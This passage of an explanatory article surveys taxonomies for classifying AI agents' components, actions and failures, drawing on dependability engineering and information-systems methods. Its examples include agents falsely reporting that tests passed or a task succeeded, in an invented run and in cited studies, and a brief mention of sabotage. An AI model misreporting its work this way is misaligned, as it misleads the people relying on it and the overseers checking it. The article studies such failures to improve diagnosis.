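# Taxonomies for AI agents: how to classify their components, actions and failures

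## Agents, traces and what a taxonomy is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and using their results to decide what to do next. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, search the web and process documents. A chatbot answers a question with one output, which a reader can check, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before it delivers anything, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

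Researchers sort such long runs into categories to make sense of them. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting the objects in a domain, such as the species and families into which biologists sort organisms. Some agent taxonomies classify an agent's parts, while others classify its actions or its failures. All of them rely on a few ideas about how an agent works and what record it leaves.

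### The agent loop

The model only turns text into text. A layer of software around it, called the harness, does everything else. At each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the task, its standing instructions, a list of tools and as much of the earlier exchange as fits. The model's output usually contains some reasoning and a request to use a tool, for example to search files, change a line or run a command. The harness carries out the request in the environment, meaning the files, servers, databases and people outside the agent, then adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or text.

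The model retains nothing of the run between calls and receives only what the harness puts into the next prompt. The harness is therefore largely responsible for memory. It stores notes, summaries or files and feeds them back, within one run or across several. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also assigns the harness other decisions, including when to check the work and how to recover from a failure.

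Researchers differ on which systems count as agents. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires an agent harness to have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, tools for perceiving and changing an environment, active management of what enters the prompt, and at least one control, such as a step limit, that works whether or not the model obeys. A fixed pipeline doesn't meet this definition, yet *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) includes one, Agentless, among the six harnesses whose failures it compares. Agentless takes the model through locating and repairing a bug in a preset order, without letting it issue commands. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, Agentless made a median of 4 model calls per run, compared with 50 to 169 for the other five harnesses. A system that makes 4 calls has far fewer chances to get stuck in a loop, so differences in failure counts depend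 partly on which systems researchers include as agents.

An evaluation harness is separate software that gives agents tasks and grades the results. The AI developer Anthropic distinguishes it from an agent harness in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), and points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the agent harness and the model together.

### What a trace records

A trace, which some authors call a trajectory or transcript, is the step-by-step record of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides the information in each step into four kinds: the model's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the concrete action that follows, and what the environment returns. They argue that many failures are visible only in the trace. For example, an agent can misread an instruction at its first step and show no outward sign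 of trouble until it enters an endless loop much later. Traces are hard to read, though, because a long one can exceed 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), most of which are irrelevant to any given failure.

A trace also has limits as evidence. The model wrote the reasoning in it, and that reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action. The agent's statements about the world can also be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with agents that worked for different parties and could not see each other's files. The researchers had to check claims such as "I have no access" against the actual state of the agent's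 computing environment. They could not tell an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood using the messages alone.

### An invented run

The following invented run is a small example for trying out different classifications. A web shop charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and someone asks an agent to fix the bug. The bug is in the tax module.

1. The agent reads the bug report.
2. It plans to change the discount module, which is the wrong one.
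3. It edits the discount module.
4. It runs the tests, which time out because the test server is down.
5. It repeats the same command three times, and each attempt times out.
6. It reports that the tests pass, and stops.

The trace would show the timeouts but perhaps not their cause, since a slow test and a dead server can produce the same message. Someone would have to check the server to tell which it was.

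Real agents do what step 6 describes. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested different agents on the same faulty tool responses. When a tool returned a 403 error, which means the server refuses access, an agent built on the model DeepSeek investigated over several steps and then reported the permission problem, while a weaker agent falsely reported success.

### What a success rate leaves out

A grader that tested the web shop would mark the invented run as failed, and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) would include that mark in its success rate. An agent that found the tax module but mistyped one character would get the same mark, as would an agent whose harness crashed before the first step. All three failures affect the success rate equally, though the developer would have to fix something different in each case.

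In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the model Qwen 3.6 Plus on 50 command-line tasks under several harnesses. It solved 25 tasks under OpenCode and 25 under OpenHands-SDK, but the failed runs ended quite differently under the two harnesses.

| How the run ended | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 25 | 25 |
| Stopped without declaring the task done | 15 | 3 |
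| Declared the task done, but the tests failed | 0 | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Reached the turn limit | 0 | 6 |
| Harness exited with an error or failed to start | 4 | 4 |
| Infrastructure error | 1 | 1 |

Some of the contrast comes from the set-up. OpenCode had no turn limit, so none of its runs could be counted in that row. Vats and Golev also take its zero for wrongly declared successes as a sign that users can trust it when it declares success. That reading is generous, because the row counts only runs with a recorded "finish" signal. A run that claimed success only in its closing message would be counted among those that stopped without declaring anything.

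Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment, which tried 18 pairings of harness and model on 100 software repairs each. Two of the pairings, Qwen3-Coder-Next under SWE-agent and Devstral-Small under mini-SWE-agent, each resolved 22. Runs that went in circles or exhausted their budget made up 95% of the Qwen pairing's 78 failures and 50% of the Devstral pairing's. Better detection of stalled runs is therefore an obvious place to start for the Qwen pairing, but the Devstral pairing has at least two problems. The researchers call such findings priorities for investigation, and they did not test whether any fix works.

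Sometimes the test needs fixing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that the results of some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% with those bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness.

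A passing result can also be misleading. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% of them as lucky, because the agents had reached a working fix through habits such as blind retries and skipped checks.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers faced a similar problem of separating causes from effects long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a defect in the code or a disturbance from outside.

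Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and produces an error. The error may spread from one component to another, and it becomes a failure only if it reaches the user. Many errors never reach the user because the system overwrites them or a check catches them. When a component fails, its failure acts as an external fault on whatever depends on it.

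In the invented run, the failure is that the shop's owner is left with the bug and a false assurance about the tests. The mistaken plan in step 2 and the altered discount module in step 3 are errors. If the server had been working, the tests might have exposed these errors and the agent might have gone back and prevented the failure. The dead server is an external fault. Another fault caused the mistaken plan, but the six steps do not show which. The bug report may have been misleading, the search tool may have missed the tax module, or the model may have reasoned badly. The word "hypothesized" in the definition is important here because naming a fault is a judgement that further evidence could overturn.

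Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault usually does harm only where the system already has a vulnerability. In the example, the vulnerability was that the harness let the agent finish without comparing its report with the test results. Restarting the server would leave that vulnerability in place for the next outage. Avižienis and colleagues would also call this an unsignalled failure, because the owner received an assurance in step 6 rather than a warning that the service had gone wrong.

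### One hierarchy or several dimensions

A label is a category that an annotator (a person or a model) assigns to all or part of a trace. The structure of the taxonomy determines how many labels an object can receive and what they can express.

In a hierarchy, each category divides into narrower ones. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into a hierarchy of 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow categories. Retrieval, for example, includes retrieval from a local collection of documents. Annotators attach these labels to short passages of a trace. An annotator who can't decide between two narrow categories can still record the broader one above them, and counts at one level can be added up to give counts at the level above. But whoever builds a hierarchy must decide which distinction comes first. If a hierarchy divides failures by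 stage (planning, editing, testing) and only then by cause, a reader who wants all the failures with an outside cause has to collect them from each stage separately.

The alternative is a set of dimensions. Each dimension is a question, such as where a failure began, that the annotator answers with one label for every object. In *The role of classification in knowledge representation* (1999), the information scientist Barbara Kwasnik calls dimensions facets and describes building such a scheme by choosing the facets, developing the categories within each, analysing the objects facet by facet, and fixing an order for citing the answers. The builder does not need complete knowledge of the domain in advance, which helps when new kinds of agent keep appearing.

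Avižienis and colleagues classify faults on eight dimensions with two possible answers each, such as whether the fault arose during development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether someone introduced it maliciously. That gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Most of the others make no sense, since a fault with a natural cause has no objective or intent. Even carefully chosen dimensions are therefore only partly independent. They draw the 31 classes as both a matrix and a tree, which hold the same information. Someone who records the answer on each dimension can arrange the answers as a tree later, but a single label from a tree may not be enough to recover them.

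Zhao and colleagues sort failed runs into five types and give each run the first type that matches, in this order: breakdowns in the exchange between model, harness and environment; stalled or exhausted runs; repairs in the wrong place; insufficient checking; and wrong or incomplete repairs. In the invented run, the dead server did not stop the agent from submitting a repair, and the agent did finish, so the first match is a repair in the wrong place. The false report belongs under insufficient checking, which comes later in the order, so the data omit it. An annotator who thought that the dead server had prevented a proper repair would choose the first type, and the data would then omit the wrong module too.

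The rule is useful because 1,100 failed runs yield 1,100 labels, and the shares add up to 100%. Asking separately whether the agent worked on the right module, whether the environment functioned and whether the final report was true would keep more information. Here the answer to all three questions is no, and each problem needs a different fix. But the annotator would then make three judgements per run instead of one, and two annotators can disagree about any of them. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept this drawback and assess each run on what the environment recorded, whether the delivered work is correct, and how the agents behaved. An agent that delivers a correct document but leaks confidential data along the way therefore gets credit for the document and a mark against its conduct.

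### Who uses a taxonomy

A taxonomy has to serve someone's purpose, whatever formal criteria it meets. *Purposefulness of classification*, in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization, makes this point, and one of its examples is a carpenter's need to classify wood. A carpenter cares about hardness and grain while a botanist cares about descent, so they can classify the same tree differently without either being wrong.

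A designer planning an agent asks which parts it needs and what can go wrong with each. For the designer, the useful fact about the invented run is that nothing compared the agent's report with the test results, because a component could do that. Someone debugging the run afterwards asks where it first went wrong and what to change. Huo and colleagues divide the debugger's problem into whether the agent failed, why, and at what point the failure became inevitable. That point is debatable in the example, since a working test server might have saved the run as late as step 4.

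An evaluator compares how often each kind of failure occurs in different systems. A single run is of little use for this. The evaluator needs categories that different annotators apply in the same way to thousands of traces, and may accept coarse categories to get that consistency.

An incident investigator starts from harm. Suppose the shop's owner relied on the agent's report, released the change, and went on overcharging customers for a week. The investigator asks who relied on which statement, what the agent had permission to do, and who could have stopped the release. This investigation focuses on the false report in step 6. The debugger would look first at the choice of the wrong module, but the investigator treats that as a routine mistake that tests are meant to catch.

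## What makes a taxonomy good

Judging a taxonomy requires knowing its purpose, because someone debugging an agent and someone investigating an incident need different information from the same trace. Some general criteria still exist, and most come from information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann set out the field's standard method in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013). They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and judged that 24 relied on intuition. Their method replaces intuition with a definition, a procedure and rules for when to stop.

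It aims for a useful taxonomy rather than the correct one, which in their view nobody can define. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), whose method generates lists of failures from a system's own traces, also starts from the position that there is no true taxonomy to recover.

### The formal definition

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two categories, which they call characteristics. The categories in a dimension must be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that every object fits exactly one of them.

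"Did the agent stop before its step limit?" is a dimension in this sense, with the categories yes and no. "What went wrong?" usually isn't, because several things can go wrong in one run.

The definition leaves open what counts as an object, which for agents could be a run, a step, a single failure or the harm that followed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies breakdowns between agents and people, therefore makes a clear unit of classification its first requirement. It also requires evidence from documented failures of deployed agents, because staged failures show only what might happen. Finally, it requires each category to reflect how much autonomy the agent had, because a user who could have stopped the agent was in a different situation from one who could not.

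### Building from concepts and from cases

The builder first uses the taxonomy's purpose to choose a meta-characteristic, the broad property from which all the categories must follow. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of computers, which would be based on speed and capacity for some buyers and on how the computer interacts with its user for others. Someone debugging agents might choose "what a developer would have to change". Builders who skip this step tend to collect every property they can observe and hope for a pattern.

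Builders can then start from cases or from concepts. Those who have plenty of cases but little understanding of the domain examine a sample, note how its members differ, and group the differences into dimensions. Those who know the domain but have few cases propose dimensions first, then look for objects that fit. Most projects need several rounds and can switch approaches between them.

To demonstrate the method, Nickerson and colleagues classified mobile applications by how people interact with them. In the first round, they examined voice calls, messaging and mobile television, and identified two dimensions: timing and the direction of information flow. In the third round, they first thought of a distinction between public and private applications, then found examples. In the sixth round, they added three more applications but found no new dimension, so they stopped with 15 applications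 and seven dimensions. The taxonomy also showed gaps, such as the fact that only one application carried information solely from the user to the provider.

The rules for when to stop building a taxonomy include objective conditions. The builder must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, and the last round must not have added, merged or split anything. Every category must contain at least one object, and no dimension or category may appear twice. These conditions depend heavily on the sample. A team that studies only coding agents may soon stop finding new failures, but its list could still be useless for a customer service agent.

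### Five subjective conditions and Ralph's three properties

The remaining conditions for stopping require judgement. A taxonomy should be concise, with few enough dimensions and categories for a person to understand and apply. Nickerson and colleagues suggest seven dimensions, plus or minus two, a figure they take from George Miller's 1956 paper on human memory. A taxonomy should also be robust, with enough dimensions and categories to separate objects that differ in ways its users care about. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that conciseness and robustness can conflict.

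"Comprehensive" can mean that a taxonomy has a place for every known object in the domain, or that it includes every dimension of interest. A list of failures can satisfy the first meaning but not the second. For example, the categories "model failure" and "other failure" cover every failed run but leave out nearly everything a developer wants to know. A taxonomy is extendible if people can add categories or dimensions when new kinds of object appear. It is explanatory if someone who knows an object's place in it also knows the object's main characteristics, though not every detail.

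In 2019, the software engineering researcher Paul Ralph proposed a shorter set of criteria, which Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023) summarise in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*. By these criteria, a good taxonomy has classes that let people tell instances apart, lets people infer an instance's relevant properties from its class, and serves its intended purpose. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen equate the first criterion with robustness and the second with explanatory power.

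Inference seems to be the more demanding standard, though. A reader who finds an application filed under "public" can infer that anyone may use it, but whoever filed it there had to know that already. A stronger standard would let the reader learn something that nobody has observed yet. Nickerson and colleagues considered requiring this and decided against it, arguing that the Linnaean taxonomy of living things is useful without it. It is worth requiring for agents. If a run is labeled "environment fault", a developer can expect the same agent to do better once the environment works. From the label "looping", the developer learns only that the agent repeated itself, which the annotator had to notice before assigning it.

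Nickerson and colleagues call these five conditions necessary but not sufficient for a taxonomy to be useful. The only sufficient condition they can offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

### Testing a common kind of list

Suppose a team sorts its failed runs into the familiar categories of hallucination (an unsupported statement by the model), tool error, looping and bad plan. The invented web shop run illustrates what is wrong with this list.

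| Label | What it describes | Where it fits the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content: a statement lacks support in the record | Step 6, the claim that the tests pass |
| Tool error | Location: the trouble appeared at a tool | Step 4, the test command that timed out |
| Looping | Pattern: the agent repeated itself over several steps | Step 5, the repeated test command |
| Bad plan | Stage: the mistake happened during planning | Step 2, the choice of the discount module |

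All four labels fit this run, so they are not mutually exclusive. They are also not exhaustive, because none of them fits an agent that plans well, opens the right file and mistypes one character, or an agent that sends confidential data to a stranger.

The labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a failure. Under the formal definition, the list is four dimensions with one category each, but a dimension needs at least two. To fix it, the team would have to add the missing categories. For example, "bad plan" belongs with "bad edit" and "bad check" on a dimension for the stage of work, and "tool error" belongs with "model error" and "harness error" on a dimension for location.

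The list does better on some of the five conditions. It is concise, but it is not robust, because a dead server and a malformed request from the agent would both count as tool errors. Adding a fifth label would be easy, but without a rule for choosing between labels, each new one creates more overlaps. The list also explains little, since an agent may loop because a server is down or because the harness has dropped earlier results from the prompt.

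Published schemes use similar categories with more structure. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, sorts failures into four groups according to whether the agent lacked knowledge or made something up, chose the wrong approach, carried out a sound approach badly, or ran into an external constraint. Fabrication, wrong strategy and timeout are narrower categories within these groups. This is clearer than the flat list, but timeouts are still a problem. The scheme puts them under external constraints "unrelated to agent capability", although an agent can also time out because it goes in circles. An annotator who follows the headings would blame the infrastructure for that failure.

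### Where the criteria conflict for agents

Careful drafting would fix most of the faults in that list, but some difficulties would remain because certain criteria are hard to satisfy together when classifying agents.

Exclusive categories suit objects with one relevant property, but agents often fail in several ways at once. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files, and 68% of the runs contained at least two. To give each run one label, they find the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which they call the critical step, and assign it to one of nine categories. In the invented run, the critical step would be the mistaken plan, since the agent never gets back to the tax module. Barke and colleagues also list and label every failure in the run, so the false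 report would still be on record.

Another solution is to classify something smaller than a run. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) divided 467 issues, code changes and related records from GitHub into 1,196 episodes with one fault each, and only then assigned labels. It also has a "mixed" category for failures in which the agent and its surroundings share responsibility. Giving each unit only one label is much easier when the units are this small. But somebody has to decide where each episode begins and ends, and several episodes from one bug report are not independent evidence.

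Li and colleagues' taxonomy also shows the tension between completeness and brevity. It has 65 types of failure in 16 families, while MAST, a widely cited list for multi-agent systems, has 14 types. When they matched the two, 63% of the GitHub episodes fell under types with no counterpart in MAST. Scope probably explains much of the difference, since they included single agents and infrastructure, while MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. Few people could keep 65 types in mind. Li and colleagues ease this problem by letting annotators use a general label when the evidence does not support a narrower one.

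A taxonomy's length matters less for a judge model, a language model that assigns labels, because the harness can supply every definition with every trace. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen make the same point about automated classification in general. They also found that a longer taxonomy is not necessarily less orderly. Omniclass and Uniclass both classify items in the construction industry, and Omniclass has more categories but scored higher on robustness, at 0.79 against 0.63. The score measures how well the wording separates one group of entries from another, so it doesn't directly measure whether people classify real objects correctly. It does suggest that taxonomy designers should worry about overlap before length.

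A taxonomy needs to be stable, but agents change quickly. A team that wants to know whether planning failures have become rarer since last year needs the same definition of a planning failure in both years. But new tools and harnesses produce new failures, and a list that nobody updates will gradually stop matching the failures that occur. Li and colleagues rechecked earlier records whenever they changed their categories, and finalized the list only when every recurring failure matched a category. This keeps one dataset consistent, but it would be expensive for a company with millions of traces. Such a company should at least number the versions of its taxonomy and keep a sample of old traces to relabel under each new version.

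Nickerson and colleagues would delete a category if they could find no object that fits it. For agents that could be a mistake, because a category for deliberate sabotage may be worth keeping so that annotators look for sabotage, even if they have never found any.

### How seldom builders check

Most taxonomy builders do not examine such conflicts in print. *An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems. Of the 160 that built one, 77% used the method of Nickerson and colleagues, but many left out its essentials. Only 53% gave a clear meta-characteristic, 48% made clear whether their categories were mutually exclusive, and 37% made clear whether they were exhaustive. Only 56 of the 164 articles evaluated a taxonomy. The most common evaluation method was to illustrate the taxonomy with real objects, which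 shows that it can be applied but not that it is useful.

The criteria for evaluating taxonomies also vary widely. Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch, in *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation* (2020), found 43 criteria in 54 articles, and about half of the criteria appeared only once. Usefulness was the most common, appearing in 34 articles, but 17 of those used the word without explaining whom or what the taxonomy was useful for. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen later reexamined the same 54 articles and found no definition for 17 of the 43 criteria.

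The two reviews share authors and probably many of the same articles, so they are not independent. Validation looks little better in software engineering, where about a third of taxonomies had none, according to a survey cited in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies* (Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues, 2022). All this work predates the current taxonomies of agents, so it is a reason to check them but not evidence that they are bad.

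Kundisch and colleagues recommend testing a taxonomy on new objects and with people who did not help build it. For agents, the criteria above reduce to four things a team can measure with these tests: coverage, agreement, how well the categories distinguish cases, and whether a label helps someone choose a remedy.

### Four measurable tests

Coverage is the share of new traces, or of failures within them, that fit a defined category. To measure it, annotators need the option to answer "none of these", and the team should count those answers. An "other" category makes any list technically exhaustive, so the team should also track how many cases fall into it. Kaplan and colleagues add the reverse measure, the share of categories that fit at least one object. In their example, a taxonomy of mugs has no category for a portable cup's closable lid, and its "ceramic" category goes unused if all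 the cups are plastic.

Even measuring a taxonomy's coverage requires judgement. Li and colleagues checked their comparison with MAST by inspecting 50 episodes individually, and judged that MAST could not express 78% of them. Matching whole types had put that figure at 66% for the same episodes, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

Agreement is how often annotators, working separately, assign the same labels. Researchers usually report it as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases. Their later checks between human annotators gave 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the dimension and the source of the records. Barke and colleagues reached an average of 0.89 on 30 traces, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions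 for each category. For example, a failure goes in one category if the agent departed from a correct plan and in another if the plan itself was wrong. The two projects used different material, so the figures do not show that Barke and colleagues' nine categories are inherently more reliable than Li and colleagues' 65.

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. Two annotators who see only the timeouts in the invented run might both blame a slow test when the server was dead. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing annotators' labels with those of experts as well as with each other. For an agent run like this one, the experts would need the server logs.

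A taxonomy discriminates if it separates cases that its users need to separate. One simple measure is the chance that two randomly picked failed runs have different labels. For the Magentic-One runs, that chance is about 0.8 with the nine categories of Barke and colleagues. For the Qwen pairing that Zhao and colleagues tested, it is only about 0.1, because nearly all of the failures were stalled or exhausted runs. A developer who wants to fix that pairing needs to divide those runs further.

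A category that distinguishes runs well may still be of little use for comparing systems. Misreading a tool's output was the critical failure in about a third of the failed runs of both Magentic-One and Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services. Blocks by safety policies or access restrictions accounted for 20.5% of the failures in Magentic-One and none in Flash, so that category distinguishes the two systems far better. Invalid tool calls were the critical failure in one of the 170 runs. An evaluator comparing these systems could drop that category and lose almost no information, although it might matter for a weaker model.

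Besides passing these three tests, a label should help a developer choose what to change. A team could sort its failed runs by whether they took an odd or an even number of steps. Every run would fit, annotators would agree perfectly, and the two groups would probably be about the same size, but the labels would not help anyone repair the agent.

Li and colleagues built this test into their method by putting failures that looked alike into separate categories if they differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. For example, if an agent's tool call fails and the agent ignores the error message and keeps trying, they class this as a failure of self-regulation, and the remedy is a limit on retries or better recovery logic. If the request was valid but the outside service had changed, they class it as an external tool failure, and the developer should check how the system tracks changes in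 that service.

A team can run a rough version of the test by giving several developers each label with its definition and asking what fix they would make. If their answers for one label vary widely, the category is probably too broad. If two labels always get the same answer, the team could merge them for debugging, though an incident investigator may still need both. Szopinski and colleagues suggest a stronger test, a controlled experiment in which two groups work on the same case but only one has the taxonomy. Researchers then compare the quality of the groups' decisions. With agents, they could apply each group's fix and count how many of the failed tasks the agent then completes.

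## Classifying the parts of an agent

The first taxonomies of language-model agents, published in 2023, classify an agent's parts. A label such as "memory" or "planner" is useful to a developer only if it names a separate part that the developer could change, and many current agents have no separate planner.

### CoALA

Much of the vocabulary for an agent's parts comes from CoALA, a scheme introduced in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). At the time, each research group described its agents in its own terms, which made the agents hard to compare. Sumers and colleagues borrowed common terms from cognitive architectures, programs that earlier AI researchers wrote to try to imitate human thought. One of these, Soar, keeps its current situation in a working memory and its rules, facts and past experiences in three long-term memories. CoALA arranges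 the same four memories around a language model.

Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as its goal, the latest observations and intermediate results. It persists between calls to the model, and the harness builds each prompt from part of it. Episodic memory holds the agent's past experiences, and semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent. Procedural memory holds the agent's ways of doing things, including its code and the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. For the web shop agent, a record of last month's tax repair would be episodic, the fact that the tax module calculates sales tax would be semantic, and a script for running the tests would be procedural.

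CoALA divides actions by what they affect. External actions, which Sumers and colleagues call grounding, interact with the physical world, people or other software. Internal actions operate on the agent's own memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Learning therefore includes both saving a one-line note and retraining the model.

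A decision cycle connects memory and action. The agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then starts again with what it has observed. Many agents skip steps. In the invented run, the agent proposed changing the discount module and did so without considering any other module, so it had no alternatives to compare.

Sumers and colleagues used the scheme to compare five well-known agents.

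| Agent | Where it acts | Long-term memory it can write to | Internal actions | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | A kitchen, through a robot | None | None | Evaluates a fixed list of 551 skills |
| ReAct | Websites, text games, Wikipedia | None | Reasoning | Proposes one action |
| Voyager | The game Minecraft | Procedural | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
| Generative Agents | A simulated world with other agents | Episodic and semantic | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
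| Tree of Thoughts | Puzzles and writing tasks | None | Reasoning | Proposes, evaluates and selects |

Some differences are easy to see in this form. Voyager writes code for a skill such as fighting a zombie, stores it and reuses it later, while SayCan has a fixed set of 551 skills. But Sumers and colleagues chose and classified these agents themselves, and one of them, Yao, had also led the work on ReAct and Tree of Thoughts. The comparison shows that CoALA can describe very different agents, but not that other people would classify them the same way.

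Sumers and colleagues also recommend CoALA as a design aid, using a shopping assistant as an example. The assistant needs semantic memory for the items on sale and episodic memory for each customer's purchases. It should be able to write to episodic memory to record new conversations, but only read semantic memory, because it shouldn't change the inventory. They consider letting an agent write to its procedural memory the riskiest, since the agent could introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions.

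### Other ways to divide an agent

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into profile, memory, planning and action. The profile is the role, such as "coder" or "teacher", that the developer gives the agent, usually in the prompt. It influences memory and planning, and all three influence action. *From Language to Action* (2025) still described this division as widely adopted.

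The two schemes use some of the same terms but divide an agent differently. In CoALA, Sumers and colleagues count reading and writing memory as actions, and treat planning as a stage in the decision cycle. Wang and colleagues put memory and planning in separate modules, and reserve the action module for turning decisions into specific outcomes. Saving a note is therefore an action under CoALA but a memory operation under the four-part scheme. Two annotators using different schemes could both count correctly and still report different numbers of actions for the same trace.

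More recent schemes mostly add parts. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists perception among the core components and puts planning and reflection under a separate heading. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds world models, tool routers and critics.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, instead groups agents into five families based on common design patterns: agents that use tools, agents with added memory, agents that plan and improve themselves, multi-agent systems, and agents that act through a body or a web browser. Each family has typical failures. For example, agents that use tools may invent tools that don't exist or get stuck in loops, and multi-agent systems may deadlock or agree on a wrong answer. The families overlap. A modern coding agent uses tools, plans and often keeps notes, so it belongs to at least three of them. This does little harm for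 teaching, and Nowaczyk chose the families partly because they are easy to teach.

He offers five dimensions for comparing systems: how the agent reasons, what memory it has, how control is arranged among agents, what the agent can affect, and what checks are placed on it. Even these don't fully meet the formal definition of a taxonomy, because the categories within a dimension aren't always mutually exclusive. The memory dimension, for example, includes scratchpads, episodic stores and semantic stores, and one agent can have all three.

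Wissuchek and Zschech ran into this problem when they built the typology in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). They dropped memory as a dimension because an agent can have both short-term and long-term memory. They could not separate reasoning from self-evaluation, or the range of an agent's actions from its interactivity, so they merged each pair. Their final version has eight dimensions with four levels each, from "non-agentic" to a speculative human-like level. Memory now appears mainly as a level of the "contextualization" dimension, ranked above agents that use only their immediate context. Ranking agents by level makes the categories exclusive, but it loses details such as what an agent remembers and where. A developer needs those details, though a buyer may need to know only that a product remembers earlier sessions.

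Wissuchek and Zschech tested the typology by having OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, find 43 systems and assign their levels. They then checked its work. This test is evidence that the levels fit real systems, but not that independent annotators would assign the same ones. When Wissuchek and Zschech classified four commercial products themselves, they had to estimate some levels because the developers had not published enough information.

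### Planning

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, sort work on planning into task decomposition, plan selection, external modules, reflection and memory. The first four categories correspond to things an agent may do when it plans. The inclusion of memory in a list of planning methods suggests that an agent's components are hard to separate.

Decomposition breaks a goal into smaller ones. HuggingGPT, for instance, splits a user's request into subtasks and hands each to a specialised model. For the web shop, a sensible decomposition would be to reproduce the double charge, find the code responsible, change it and run the tests. The agent in the invented run skipped the first two steps.

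Plan selection means generating several candidate plans and choosing among them. In Tree of Thoughts, the model writes several possible next steps towards a solution and rates them. A search procedure then expands the promising ones and can return to an earlier branch if a later choice leads nowhere. This requires many more calls to the model than following a single plan.

An external planner is a separate program that searches for a plan. In the LLM+P system, the language model translates the task into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program finds a sequence of steps, and the language model translates that sequence back into ordinary language. If the model mistranslates the task, the planner can produce a correct plan for the wrong task.

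Revision changes a plan in response to feedback. Wang and colleagues classify feedback by whether it comes from the environment, a person or a model. ReAct reconsiders its plan after every tool result. The DEPS paper found that knowing only whether a task had succeeded was often not enough to correct the plan, so its Minecraft agent receives a detailed explanation of why a step failed.

Some agents plan everything in advance. ReWOO writes a complete plan, with placeholders for the results of its tools, before calling any of them. Wang and colleagues consider planning without feedback suitable mainly for simple tasks. Nowaczyk is more favourable to ReWOO, citing evaluations in which it used fewer tokens and coped better when tools failed. He also points out that a supervisor can check such a plan, estimate its cost and approve it before the agent acts.

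These categories describe different aspects of planning, so one agent can fit all of them. An annotator would do better to ask separately whether the agent broke down the task, compared alternatives, used something other than the model to do the search, and revised the plan. In the invented run, the agent hardly broke down the task and did none of the other three. The label "planning failure" would hide three possible fixes: requiring the agent to reproduce the bug, making it compare two modules, or making it reconsider after a timeout.

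Some methods are hard to classify even with these questions. Wang and colleagues put Tree of Thoughts under planning without feedback, although the model rates its own partial solutions. They put Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and improves its own output, under planning with feedback. The difference is whether the model judges an unfinished plan or a finished draft. An annotator may not be able to tell these apart in a long stretch of reasoning.

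### Memory

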